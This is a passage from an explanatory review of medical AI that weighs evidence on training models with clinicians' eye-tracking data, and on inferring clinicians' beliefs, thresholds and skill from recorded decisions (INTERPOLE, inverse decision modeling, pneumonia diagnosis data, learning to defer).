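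CoGaze's headline result is a gain of 23.2 percentage points in AUROC over the best competing model at recognizing tuberculosis on X-rays from Shenzhen, without training on labelled examples from that collection. But the competing models differ from CoGaze in many ways besides gaze. When Liu and colleagues added the gaze loss to a simpler version of their own model, the F1 score for findings in its written reports rose from 0.507 to 0.522. Removing the clinical context, a few lines about the patient, from the full model lowered F1 from 0.525 to 0.499, so the context apparently helped more than the gaze recordings.

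Even the gain of 1.5 points is uncertain. With gaze recordings for 18 X-rays, the full model scored 0.489, which is lower than the simpler version with no gaze. Its score then rose steadily as the researchers added recordings. A very small amount of gaze data may make the model worse, or scores may vary by a point or two between training runs. The paper gives no range for these scores, and this set of comparisons has no baseline score for the full model without gaze.

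The loss formula also mattered. With the same recordings, F1 was 0.503, 0.513 or 0.525 depending on how the loss measured the mismatch between the model and the radiologist. That spread is larger than the gain from adding gaze. A team that tries several formulas and reports the best result will tend to overstate what gaze contributes.

Models can also achieve competitive results without gaze. Two recent report-writing models in the CoGaze comparison, neither of which uses gaze, scored 0.505, while GazeX reports 0.460 on X-rays from the same Boston collection. The papers may have averaged their scores differently, so this ranking is tentative.

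Smaller studies show that the gains can be fragile. In *Enhancing colorectal polyp classification using gaze-based attention networks* (2025), Guo, Hu and colleagues had one senior endoscopist sort 585 images of bowel polyps into three types while an eye tracker recorded where the endoscopist looked. They trained six networks with and without a gaze loss and tested them on 115 images. The best network classified 100 images correctly with gaze and 99 without. ResNet18, an older and smaller network, fell from 98 to 96 with gaze. Across the six networks, gaze added an average of three correct images.

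Two of the networks each classified seven more images correctly when trained with gaze, but one of those gains is doubtful. For EfficientNet-B0 trained without gaze, one table in the paper gives an accuracy equivalent to 93 correct images and another gives 99, so gaze added either seven correct images or one. The same endoscopist supplied both the gaze and the classification, so the networks may have become better at agreeing with that person without becoming better at judging polyps.

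Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 41 studies. They could not calculate an average effect because the tasks, models and measures varied too much. One result they list is a rise in accuracy from 55.3% to 58.8% in grading arthritis on knee X-rays. They write that evidence from several kinds of task consistently favours gaze, but also that "the evidence is not uniformly positive". They cite two teams, including Karargyris and colleagues, that found only limited improvements over strong models without gaze. Another weak result is that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' method did not improve localization on EGD-CXR.

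### Would any map have done?

If a model improves when its developers add gaze data to its training, the improvement may not come from copying clinicians' reasoning. The extra training task may have helped regardless of its content, for example by keeping the model from memorizing its training images. The model may have used the gaze data to learn that the lungs matter and the background does not, which it could also have learned from an outline of the lungs. Or it may have used the data to locate the disease, as it could have with a hand-drawn box. Copying clinicians' reasoning would have helped only if the model picked up something about how radiologists work through an image.

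Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, tested the first possibility by giving their network random attention maps. The network, VCC-Net, divides an X-ray into many small regions and decides which of them should exchange information. It does this by computing a distance between each pair of regions:

D = D_f + α × D_a

D_f is the difference between the network's representations of the two regions, D_a is the difference in how much attention they received, and α sets the influence of attention. Each region then exchanges information with its nearest neighbours. If a radiologist looked closely at two patches of lung and ignored the shoulder, the formula places the patches closer together and the shoulder farther from them.

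On X-rays from a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) dataset, the network was right 83.2% of the time without attention maps, 82.4% with random maps and 86.0% with maps of radiologists' gaze, so the content of the maps seems to have mattered here. For tuberculosis, Wu and colleagues recorded a radiologist's mouse movements instead of eye movements. Accuracy was 88.4% without maps, 90.9% with random maps and 91.3% with the radiologist's maps, so random maps gave more than four-fifths of the improvement.

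| Task and study | No attention data | Random attention | Clinician's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, Wu and colleagues | 83.2% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Tuberculosis with mouse traces, Wu and colleagues | 88.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Polyp type, best network, Guo and colleagues | 86.1% | Not reported | 87.0% |
| Polyp type, ResNet18, Guo and colleagues | 85.2% | Not reported | 83.5% |
| Findings in reports (F1), Liu and colleagues | 0.507 | Not reported | 0.522 |

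Real gaze beat random maps by only a small number of images. The pneumothorax accuracies are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test set of 250 images. If so, the margin was nine images. For tuberculosis, it was about ten images out of 2,200.

The full version of VCC-Net predicts where a radiologist would look and feeds that prediction into the formula in place of real gaze or random maps. This raised accuracy on the pneumothorax images to 88.4%, higher than with the radiologists' actual gaze. Wu and colleagues suggest that radiologists sometimes dwell on harmless structures and that the predicted maps leave these out. If so, the model did better by departing from what radiologists did. But the part of the network that predicts gaze also learns from the diagnostic labels, so its maps partly predict where the disease is.

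The researchers may have chosen α using the test images, which could have inflated the 88.4% accuracy. They tried several values on this dataset, and the best one produced exactly that figure. Although accuracy rose, the model's AUROC was 0.861, the same as that of the best ordinary network trained without gaze. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where a model draws the line between positive and negative.

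Random maps are also a weak control. Many of their bright spots will fall on the shoulders, the neck or the empty background, where no radiologist would look for a collapsed lung. A network trained with gaze could outperform one trained with random maps just by learning to focus on the chest. Two other controls would test this. One pairs each X-ray with the gaze recorded on a different patient's X-ray, which keeps radiologists' general habits but removes anything specific to the patient. The other replaces gaze with a plain outline of the lungs and heart. The main comparisons for GazeX, CoGaze, VCC-Net and the polyp networks include neither control. Both matter because, in REFLACX, a single average gaze map matched the abnormalities almost as well as the gaze recorded on the X-ray itself.

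These comparisons also leave out what else the clinicians could have done with their time. Someone who reads 1,700 X-rays at an eye tracker could instead correct labels or draw boxes around findings. By Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' seven-to-one estimate, drawing boxes could be the better use of an expert's time if that time has to be set aside specially. GazeX provides some evidence in favor of gaze, since it located findings about as well as models trained directly on boxes.

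We also know little about whether the benefit of gaze carries over to other hospitals. GazeX wrote reports for X-rays from a separate public collection, and CoGaze did well on images from several outside sources, which shows that the finished models transfer. But the comparisons that isolate gaze used X-rays from the same Boston collection as the gaze recordings. Wu and colleagues trained and tested VCC-Net separately on each dataset, and Guo and colleagues had data from one hospital. Duan and colleagues recommend experiments that change only the gaze and tests that move across sites. A convincing study would do both.

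Even with these controls, a gain might only mean that gaze shows a model where to look. A claim about reasoning needs evidence that the order of looking matters. The third GazeX module comes closest to providing it, because scores fell when the researchers removed the module. But a model might benefit just as much from restoring an arbitrary order, such as top to bottom, in which case the radiologists' sequence would have contributed nothing of its own.

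### Gaze and shortcuts

Developers often promote gaze as a way to stop models from relying on shortcuts, and it could plausibly work when the shortcut is something radiologists ignore, such as lettering in the corner of the image. Duan and colleagues say that EG-ViT, a network that uses gaze to mask parts of the image, corrects shortcut learning in this way.

Chest drains are a harder case because radiologists do look at them, since they have to report whether tubes and other devices are in the right place. GazeX's predicted gaze matched real gaze especially closely for a group of categories that included support devices, so the model had learned to include the devices in its predicted gaze. A drain for a collapsed lung also sits between the lung and the chest wall, close to the signs of the collapse. A mask that keeps what radiologists looked at will therefore often keep the drain.

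When Wu and colleagues ran EG-ViT on their pneumothorax images, its accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 83.6% for a standard network of the same general type without gaze. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.753 compared with 0.842. This is not decisive, because researchers testing a rival's method may not get its best performance. Still, a model that had stopped relying on a misleading feature and started using signs of the disease would ideally improve on both measures.

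Much of the other evidence on shortcuts consists of attention maps, which researchers use to show that a gaze-trained model focuses on the lungs. These maps can reveal that a model is using the background, but they are much less useful when the shortcut and the disease lie in the same place. A bright patch over the edge of the lung could mean that the model is responding to the collapse or to the drain. The better test is to score the model separately on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients who still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded. Wu and colleagues do not divide their pneumothorax results this way.

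A clinician who suspects that a model is relying on drains could also say so. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and 5 of 100 patients without a collapsed lung have one. A model that only detects drains will be right about 80 of the first group and 95 of the second, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Once told of the problem, a developer, or a coding agent working from the clinician's instructions, can give more weight in training to collapsed lungs without drains and to drains without collapsed lungs. If the weighting makes drains equally common in both groups, detecting them is no better than guessing, and the model has to rely on something else.

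When the shortcut is known, this approach addresses it directly, needs no eye tracker, and produces a list of patients with and without drains on which to check the result. But the model needs enough of the unusual patients to learn from. In the example, only 5 people have a drain without a collapsed lung, and giving each of them a very large weight could lead the model to memorize their X-rays.

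The main drawback of direct instruction is that somebody has to notice the shortcut first. Gaze might remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed, if it lies where radiologists do not look. The two methods should therefore suit different problems, and direct instruction is probably better for chest drains. A fair comparison would apply each method to the same model and report the results for patients without drains.

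### Looking without seeing

Gaze supervision assumes that where clinicians look shows what they are examining, an assumption that research on missed findings has complicated since the 1970s. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used eye tracking to divide missed findings into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the lesion. In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at it too briefly to register it as suspicious. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer, often taken to mean about a second or more, but does not report it. Kundel and Nodine's 1978 paper with Dennis Carmody, *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-Making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, classed about 30% of missed lung nodules as search errors, 25% as recognition errors and 45% as decision errors.

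On those figures, radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. In those cases, gaze data would have been useful to a model because it included the location of a nodule that the report left out. A developer could even flag for a second check any area that a radiologist looked at for a long time but didn't mention in the report. This would cause false alarms, since radiologists also dwell on normal structures, but it could help find nodules they missed.

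GazeX discards most of this information because it learns only from gaze in the 2.5 seconds before each mention of an abnormality. As with RadGazeIntent, a nodule that a radiologist studies and dismisses without mentioning gets no label of its own, so GazeX would learn nothing about the faint shadow from Reader C's look at it.

The same rule weakens the claim that GazeX enforces systematic inspection of the whole image. Its training videos show where radiologists looked shortly before naming a problem. They mostly omit the earlier search, including areas the radiologists checked and found normal. A model trained on these videos may learn where each disease usually appears without learning to check everywhere.

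Radiologists can look directly at a large object on a scan without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a typical nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on another task.

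A gaze map from one of those 12 radiologists would have marked the gorilla's position but would not have shown whether the radiologist noticed it. Similarly, a gaze loss can move a model's attention onto a lesion, but the model still has to recognize the lesion.

AI models might also omit unexpected findings because of the task they are set, though the mechanism would be different. A classifier with 14 possible findings cannot report a fifteenth, even an obvious one. A model that answers questions may correctly describe fluid in the lungs but not mention a broken rib if the question was only about the fluid. Models that write full reports are less restricted, but many of them, including CoGaze, also receive the reason for the examination. That information improved CoGaze's average score, but it might also narrow what the model reports, much as the instruction to look for nodules seems to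 have narrowed what the radiologists noticed.

One failure that Liu and colleagues describe fits this pattern. In the clinical context, the stated purpose of the X-ray was to check the position of pacemaker leads. CoGaze described the leads correctly but reported clear lungs, missing a mild partial collapse at the base of the left lung. The researchers attribute the omission to the model's difficulty with subtle findings. They may well be right, because CoGaze also missed faint shadows at the lung bases in a patient whose stated problem was breathlessness, which should have directed it towards the lungs.

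Researchers could test the two explanations by giving CoGaze the same image with different stated reasons for the X-ray. If the collapse was too faint, CoGaze should miss it whatever the reason. If the context narrowed the report, CoGaze should mention the collapse more often when the reason is "breathlessness" instead of "pacemaker check", or when it gets no context. An average F1 score cannot separate the two explanations, because better reporting of the findings that the context suggests could offset worse reporting of everything else.

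## How can a clinician's beliefs be inferred from recorded decisions?

An eye tracker can record where a clinician looked, but no instrument records what the clinician believed, so researchers have to infer beliefs from the test results and decisions in patients' records. They use a human model, which is a statistical model of how a clinician looks, believes or decides, fitted to records of that clinician's behaviour. This is hard because the records leave out the clinician's reasons. In the earlier example, they would show that Reader B reported a nodule and Reader C didn't, but not that the difference came from their thresholds.

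### One decision, several explanations

Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of a disease, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have the disease and 40 of those test negative, as do 720 of the 800 without the disease. If the patient tests negative, the risk is therefore 40 in 760, or 5.3%.

Dr Moss and Dr Hale both stop testing at this point. Moss wrongly believes the sensitivity is 0.95, so he puts the remaining risk at 1.4%, below his threshold of 5%. Hale knows the true sensitivity and puts the risk at 5.3%, but her threshold is 10%. Their records look the same, although Moss has made a factual mistake and Hale has made a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

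Moss and Hale decide differently when a patient has a 40% prior risk. After a negative test, Moss puts the risk at 3.6% and stops testing, while Hale puts it at 12.9% and orders another test.

It would be easy to conclude that a wide range of patients solves the problem, but it doesn't. A clinician stops after one negative test when

prior odds × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity < threshold odds

where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the sensitivity and specificity are the ones the clinician believes in. For Moss, this holds whenever the prior risk is below 49%. Now take Dr Reyes, who knows the true sensitivity and has a threshold of 17.4%. She also stops whenever the prior risk is below 49%. After one negative test, Moss and Reyes make the same decision for every possible patient.

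To tell them apart, we need decisions made with different amounts of evidence. If an untested patient has a 10% risk, Moss orders a test, because 10% is above his threshold, and Reyes does not. This still assumes that each of them uses the same threshold before and after a test, and that both judge the prior risk correctly. If they could misjudge the prior risk as well, we would have to estimate that error from the same records.

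### Copying the action or guessing the goal

Behavioural cloning avoids the problem by training a model to predict each decision from the patient's record, without modelling beliefs. Given enough patients with one negative test, a clone of Moss and a clone of Reyes would be the same model. When decisions depend on a long history, developers often use a recurrent neural network, which compresses the history into a list of numbers that a clinician can't readily interpret.

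Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the clinician's goal. It assumes that the clinician acts optimally for some reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and searches for the one that best explains the decisions. Standard versions also assume that the clinician's beliefs are correct, so the only way to explain why Moss stops testing below 49% is to give him Reyes's threshold of 17.4%.

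This would badly misrepresent what Moss cares about. If a clinician weighs only missed cases against needless tests, a threshold of p implies that they consider a missed case (1 − p)/p times as bad as a needless test. For Moss the true figure is 19, but the method would estimate 4.75, making him seem less concerned about missed cases than he is, when the problem is that he is poorly informed.

### How INTERPOLE works

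*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük et al., 2023) presents INTERPOLE, a method that estimates a clinician's beliefs and thresholds together without assuming that the beliefs are accurate or the decisions optimal.

The analyst begins by listing the states a patient can be in, the actions the clinician can take and the results that can come back. A belief b is then a set of probabilities, one for each state, that add up to 1. After the clinician takes action a and sees result z, the new belief in state s′ is

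b_new(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(z | a, s′)

The sum runs over all the states s the patient could have been in before, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. T is the chance the clinician assigns to a patient in state s moving to s′, and O is the chance the clinician assigns to a patient in s′ producing result z. For Moss's original patient, whose disease status does not change between tests, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for disease and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for health. Rescaled, these are 1.4% and 98.6%.

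T and O describe the clinician's thinking and may differ from the real disease process. If INTERPOLE estimated a sensitivity of 0.95 from Moss's records, that would be the sensitivity Moss believes the test has, and the actual sensitivity could be 0.8.

The next part of the model connects beliefs to actions. Each action has a point in the space of possible beliefs, called its mean vector μ, and the clinician is more likely to choose an action the closer the current belief is to its point:

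π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ exp(−η‖b − μ_a′‖²)

Here the sum runs over all the actions, and η controls how consistent the clinician is. If η is zero, the clinician chooses at random. If it is very large, the clinician almost always takes the action whose point is nearest the belief. With two actions, the clinician is equally likely to choose either when the belief is halfway between their points, so the halfway mark works as a decision threshold.

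Hale's threshold of 10% could come from a "stop" point at a risk of 2% and a "test again" point at 18%. Under the formula with η = 100, she stops 95% of the time when she puts the risk at 5.3%, and 13% of the time when she puts it at 12.9%. With η = 10, she would stop only 58% of the time at 5.3%. Using probabilities matters for fitting because clinicians don't always make the same decision in the same situation, and a single unusual decision shouldn't change the estimate much.

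The program then searches for the values of T, O, the starting belief, the mean vectors and η that best explain the records. It can't calculate them directly, because nobody recorded which state each patient was in. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps, much like a standard method called expectation-maximization, or EM. In the E-step, it uses the current guess to estimate how likely each patient was to be in each state at each visit, given everything recorded before and after. In the M-step, it adjusts the values to make the records more probable under those estimates. It stops when it can't improve the fit.

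The records contain both the clinician's actions and the patients' test results. The test results come from the real disease process, so fitting them pulls O towards the test's true accuracy, even when the clinician believes something else. Adding more patients would not remove this bias, because each one adds results as well as actions. If anything, INTERPOLE probably makes clinicians look better informed than they are. It also returns a single best set of values instead of a range. If two explanations fit almost equally well, as they would for Moss and Reyes, the user sees only one of them.

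| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | What it could conclude about Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The action that follows each record | Nothing about beliefs or goals | He stops after a negative test if the prior risk is below 49% |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | The goal | Correct beliefs, optimal decisions | His threshold is 17.4% |
| INTERPOLE | Beliefs and thresholds | A list of states, and the two formulas above | He believes in a sensitivity of 0.95 and has a threshold of 5%, if his records vary enough |

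### Recovering the beliefs of a simulated doctor

Researchers can check an estimated belief against the real one only if they have simulated the clinician. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who repeats a test until ready to declare the patient healthy or diseased. Half the patients have the disease, and the test is poor, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. The doctor knows this in one version of the simulation, but in another is biased and believes the sensitivity is 0.8.

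After two negative results, the biased doctor puts the odds of disease at (0.2/0.6)², or 1 to 9, and so is 90% sure that the patient is healthy and stops testing. Someone who knew the true sensitivity would be only 69% sure. INTERPOLE correctly estimated that this doctor needs to be about 90% sure before declaring a patient healthy. A rival method, which first estimates the test's true accuracy and then fits the decisions, estimated this threshold at about 70%. It reproduced the decision to stop after two negative results, but wrongly attributed it to a lower threshold instead of the doctor's overestimate of the test's sensitivity.

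A doctor who overrates a test's sensitivity gives too much weight to negative results. With the true figures, one positive and one negative result cancel out and leave the risk at 50%, but this doctor would estimate it at 40%. The doctor's decisions about patients with mixed results therefore help to separate the doctor's beliefs from the doctor's threshold.

Hüyük and colleagues scored each method by its belief mismatch, which is the KL divergence between the doctor's real and estimated beliefs, summed over the course of each patient's testing. In units of 0.001, the mismatch for the biased doctor was 3.8 for INTERPOLE and between 83 and 85 for the three other methods that estimate beliefs. If a doctor is really 90% sure, an estimate of 69% gives a mismatch of 124 on that one belief, and an estimate of 87% gives about 3.8. When the doctor's beliefs were accurate, INTERPOLE scored 0.6 and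 the other methods scored between 26 and 43.

A behavioural clone produces no estimate of the doctor's beliefs that could be scored, but it predicted when the biased doctor would stop about as well as INTERPOLE did, with an error of 2.22 compared with 2.14. Accurately predicting a doctor's decisions is therefore little evidence that a model explains them correctly.

The simulation made INTERPOLE's task easier than it would be with real records. For the biased doctor, the researchers gave INTERPOLE the correct starting belief, T and η, so it only had to estimate the test's accuracy and the mean vectors. They fixed the starting belief because, in training, different combinations of starting belief and test accuracy had explained the data equally well. This is the same kind of problem as the one with Moss and Reyes, and an analyst with real records can't solve it by supplying the correct value.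 The simulated doctor also followed INTERPOLE's formulas, which real doctors may not.

### Memory clinics and a sceptical clinician

Hüyük and colleagues then applied INTERPOLE to 1,626 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research study. Most had three consecutive visits at six-month intervals. The possible states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and the decision at each visit was whether to order a brain MRI. The results were the everyday functioning score that clinicians recorded at every visit and, when there was a scan, the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

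The researchers used the fitted model to look for questionable decisions. They called a diagnosis belated if the model predicted a scan at one visit, the clinician didn't order it, and a later scan then raised the estimated belief in one diagnosis to at least 90%. Belated diagnoses occurred in 6.5% of patients. The researchers also estimated that 19% of scans were uninformative, meaning that no possible result would have changed the clinician's belief much. Among patients who already had signs of impairment at their first visit, the share was 26%.

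These percentages are only as reliable as the model, which did not predict scans very well. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for the behavioural clone, so INTERPOLE lost almost no predictive performance by being interpretable, but neither method could explain most of the recorded decisions. One reason may be that the study's protocol schedules many of the scans, so some of the "decisions" could reflect the timetable or a missed appointment more than anybody's beliefs.

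The researchers also surveyed nine clinicians from four countries, without saying which method was their own. All nine preferred a picture of the estimated beliefs to a table of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to reward functions as a description of how doctors order scans. The survey shows that clinicians like the format, but not that the estimated beliefs were those of the doctors who treated the patients.

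One of the nine made a more serious objection, calling the idea that the MRI had provided the example patient's diagnosis "false". The clinician thought the patient's functioning score had revealed the impairment, and that a slight worsening in the score had probably prompted the scan. Guidelines recommend MRI for patients like this mainly to exclude other causes of the symptoms, such as those that need surgery, and a systematic review had found it poor at detecting early dementia.

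If that is right, the model was missing the belief that mattered most. A doctor who orders a scan to rule out a tumour has a probability of a tumour in mind, but the analyst's list of states contained only normal functioning, impairment and dementia, so INTERPOLE had to explain the scan with one of those. A scan that it classed as uninformative could have been very informative about the tumour. Hüyük and colleagues defend the short list by arguing that doctors themselves reason with these states. They also say that INTERPOLE describes how a person is effectively behaving and doesn't identify their real intentions.

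### Choosing what to assume, and letting beliefs change

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) places methods for learning from recorded decisions in a common framework. A "planner" is a function that turns a set of parameters, such as goals, knowledge and biases, into behaviour. An "inverse planner" infers those parameters from recorded behaviour. The analyst fixes some of the parameters in advance and estimates the rest. Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are special cases that fix different parameters.

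Jarrett and colleagues cite a proof that nothing useful about a person's goals or beliefs can be inferred from behaviour alone, so an analyst always has to fix some assumption about the person. In the earlier example, an analyst who fixes the sensitivity at 0.8 will conclude that Moss has a high threshold, and one who fixes the threshold at 5% will conclude that he overrates the test. The framework can't determine which conclusion is right, but it does require the analyst to state the assumption. It also allows for assumptions weaker than perfect rationality. In their own example, the researchers estimate quantities such as how flexible a person's decisions are and how optimistic the person's beliefs are.

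INTERPOLE keeps T and O fixed throughout the records, so the modelled clinician can learn about a patient from one visit to the next but never learns anything new about the disease or the test. This assumption is reasonable for a few months of data but much less so for decades. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) drops it. In a contextual bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options, sees how each choice turns out, and learns which features of an option matter. The inverse problem is to infer from the choices what the person believed at each point.

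They studied liver transplantation in the United States, using data on patients registered between 1995 and 2020. Each time a liver became available, a decision-maker had to choose a patient from the waiting list. The model scores each waiting patient using a weighted sum of eight features, including age, dialysis, life support and blood-type mismatch. A higher score makes a patient more likely to be chosen. The weights represent the decision-maker's current beliefs about the value of a transplant, and they can change over time.

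Two algorithms can estimate the weights. Bayesian ICB assumes that the decision-maker updates them by the rules of probability after each outcome. Because the data don't include how the decision-maker judged each outcome, the program has to sample plausible values. Nonparametric Bayesian ICB drops the updating rule and assumes only that beliefs tend to change gradually. The researchers applied this version to the real transplant data. It seems safer for people who may not learn by textbook rules, although it could blur an abrupt change, such as one that follows a new guideline.

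They hope policymakers will use the method to check whether guidelines work. Suppose a guideline tells doctors to rely on features A and B instead of C. If the estimated weight on A rises but the weight on B doesn't, the guideline has only half succeeded, and its writers can revise it.

The weights still combine beliefs with values. If the weight on age increases, doctors may have learned that younger patients benefit more from a transplant, or they may have come to feel that younger patients should have priority. The "decision-maker" is also a composite of many hospitals and the national rules they follow, so the weights could change without any individual changing their mind.

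### Separating radiologists' skill from their thresholds

Economists have studied the same problem with far more data but less detail about each decision. Some earlier work simplified the problem with assumptions. For example, according to Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck et al., 2016) treated doctors as equally skilled and let only their thresholds vary.

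Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, let both skill and preferences vary between radiologists. They studied 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US Veterans Health Administration. The 3,199 radiologists who read them had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia. A diagnosis counted as missed if the patient went home without it and received it within the next 10 days.

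Their test for differences in skill is whether radiologists who diagnose more cases also miss more. Suppose two radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 similar patients. One diagnoses pneumonia in 90 of them and misses 5 cases. The other diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. If both ranked patients in the same order and differed only in their threshold for diagnosis, the second would catch every case the first caught, and perhaps a few more. The second should then miss no more than 5, so missing 15 means that radiologist ranks patients less accurately.

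In the real data, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. But radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, so they can't all have been equally skilled.

Chan and colleagues measured how much radiologists' skill varied by fitting a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of how ill the patient is and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is strong enough. Skill is the correlation between the signal and how ill the patient actually is. It averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. That corresponds to diagnosing pneumonia when its probability is above about 13%, and most radiologists' thresholds were between 11% and 15%.

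In this model, giving every radiologist the same skill removed 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in misses. Giving them all the same attitude to misses removed 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and had no significant effect on misses. Skill affects diagnosis rates because a radiologist who is less sure which patients are ill, and who thinks misses are much worse than false alarms, has good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often. For this reason, requiring all radiologists to use the same cutoff on their signals made outcomes slightly worse in the researchers' simulations. Improving the accuracy of the least skilled radiologists worked much better.

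The design depended on several conditions that most hospital data don't meet:

- **Patients reached radiologists more or less at random.** The X-ray went to whoever was on call. The researchers checked this against 77 characteristics of patients and their orders, and found small imbalances overall but negligible ones in 44 of the 104 hospital groups. Their main results held in those 44.
- **Misses came to light later.** Untreated pneumonia usually gets worse, and the patient comes back. False alarms stayed hidden, because after a course of antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia. A miss would also stay hidden if the patient went to a hospital outside the system.
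- **The signals had a known shape.** The model assumes that the patient's condition and the radiologist's signal follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Without an assumption of this kind, Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as only "partially identified", meaning that the data narrow down the possibilities but don't settle on one.
- **Radiologists knew how skilled they were.** The model has each of them choose the best cutoff for their own accuracy.

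The simple test relies mainly on the random assignment, so the finding that skill varies is fairly secure. The exact percentages depend on all four conditions and on an estimate of the share of X-rays that had nothing to do with pneumonia, such as those for a suspected broken rib. The researchers estimated that share at about a third.

The assumption about self-knowledge brings back the problem of Moss and Reyes. A radiologist may diagnose a lot of pneumonia because they fear missing it, or because they misjudge their own accuracy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish these explanations, and that what they call preferences could equally be mistaken beliefs. With almost five million X-rays, they could separate skill from everything else but not values from misplaced confidence, and a single clinician will have only a tiny fraction of that number.

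### Auditing a clinician or copying one

An analyst might fit a model of a clinician to audit them, looking for where their beliefs depart from the evidence. A developer might use the same model as a target for a diagnostic system, so that the system updates its beliefs and makes decisions as the clinician does. Jarrett and colleagues intend their framework for the first use, to inspect and understand behaviour rather than copy it faithfully.

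An auditor would tell Moss that the test's measured sensitivity is 0.8, not the 0.95 he estimated, whereas a faithful copy of him would keep the mistake. Of 1,000 patients with a 40% prior risk, 400 have the disease and 80 of those test negative. Moss and the copy would both stop testing all 80, and Moss would see nothing wrong with the copy's recommendations if he reviewed them.

A developer could also keep Moss's threshold but replace his belief with the correct one. This would change the decision even for the original patient, whose true risk of 5.3% is just above the 5% that Moss is willing to accept. This compromise is attractive because it preserves the clinician's preferences and corrects his mistaken beliefs, but it only works if the analyst has separated the two correctly. If the clinician was really Reyes, the system would order tests for patients she had knowingly decided not to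 test further. If the analyst mistook Moss for Reyes, the system would use a threshold of 17.4% and repeat his decisions, treating his error as a preference.

Auditors can tolerate this uncertainty better because they can ask the clinician. If Moss says that the test catches 95% of cases, that largely settles the matter. A developer who trains a system on thousands of old records usually can't ask the clinicians who made the decisions, though sending a short questionnaire about test accuracy to those who are still available would take little effort.

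Audits are also limited by the standard they use to judge decisions. INTERPOLE classifies a diagnosis as belated when a clinician departs from the typical pattern in the data, so it can't detect a delay that is itself typical. For example, it wouldn't flag the lack of an early scan as a delay if almost no clinicians ordered one. To find a habit that most clinicians share, an auditor needs evidence from outside their decisions, such as a test's measured accuracy or patients' later outcomes.

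The pneumonia study suggests another reason not to copy decisions directly. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed more patients partly to compensate for their own uncertainty. A model trained on their decisions would learn to diagnose just as many, even if it could read the X-rays more accurately and did not need the extra caution. Applying the radiologists' threshold of about 13% to the model's own probabilities would make more sense, as long as those probabilities are accurate.

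## How much data does it take to model an individual clinician?

A clinician's beliefs are hard to recover from records, but a model of the clinician does not always need them. In deferral, for example, a system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a clinician. To defer well, it has to predict which cases that clinician is likely to get right. How much data this takes depends on how finely the system has to distinguish between cases and on whether it needs a model of the individual or could use one of the average clinician.

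### When to hand over a case

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for a system in which every error counts equally. For a case x, the system should defer when

max P(y | x) ≤ P(clinician is right | x)

The left side is the probability of the most likely diagnosis y. If that is 70%, and the clinician is right on 80% of cases like this one, the system should defer. The developer can subtract a penalty from the right side to account for the clinician's time. A clinician who is less accurate than the model overall should still get the cases where they are more likely to be right, which may include those where they know something missing from the model's data.

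One way to apply the rule is to train a network to diagnose and another to predict whether the clinician will be right, and then compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with an extra output, "defer". Its loss on each training case is

L = −log q(correct diagnosis) − r × log q(defer)

where the outputs q add up to 1, and r is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if not. When the clinician was wrong, only the first term remains, so the network has to learn the diagnosis. When the clinician was right, raising either output helps. In the example, the ideal outputs are 0.70/1.80 = 0.39 for the best diagnosis and 0.80/1.80 = 0.44 for "defer", so the network defers.

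The developer can also reduce the weight of the first term on cases the clinician got right. This focuses a small network's training on the cases the clinician got wrong, which is almost the opposite of imitating the clinician.

Mozannar and Sontag compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who always recognized five categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training photographs, the system was right 70.1% of the time with one network and 62.3% with two. But the expert had labelled all 2,000, more than most clinicians would label for a research project.

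### CoDoC and the average reader

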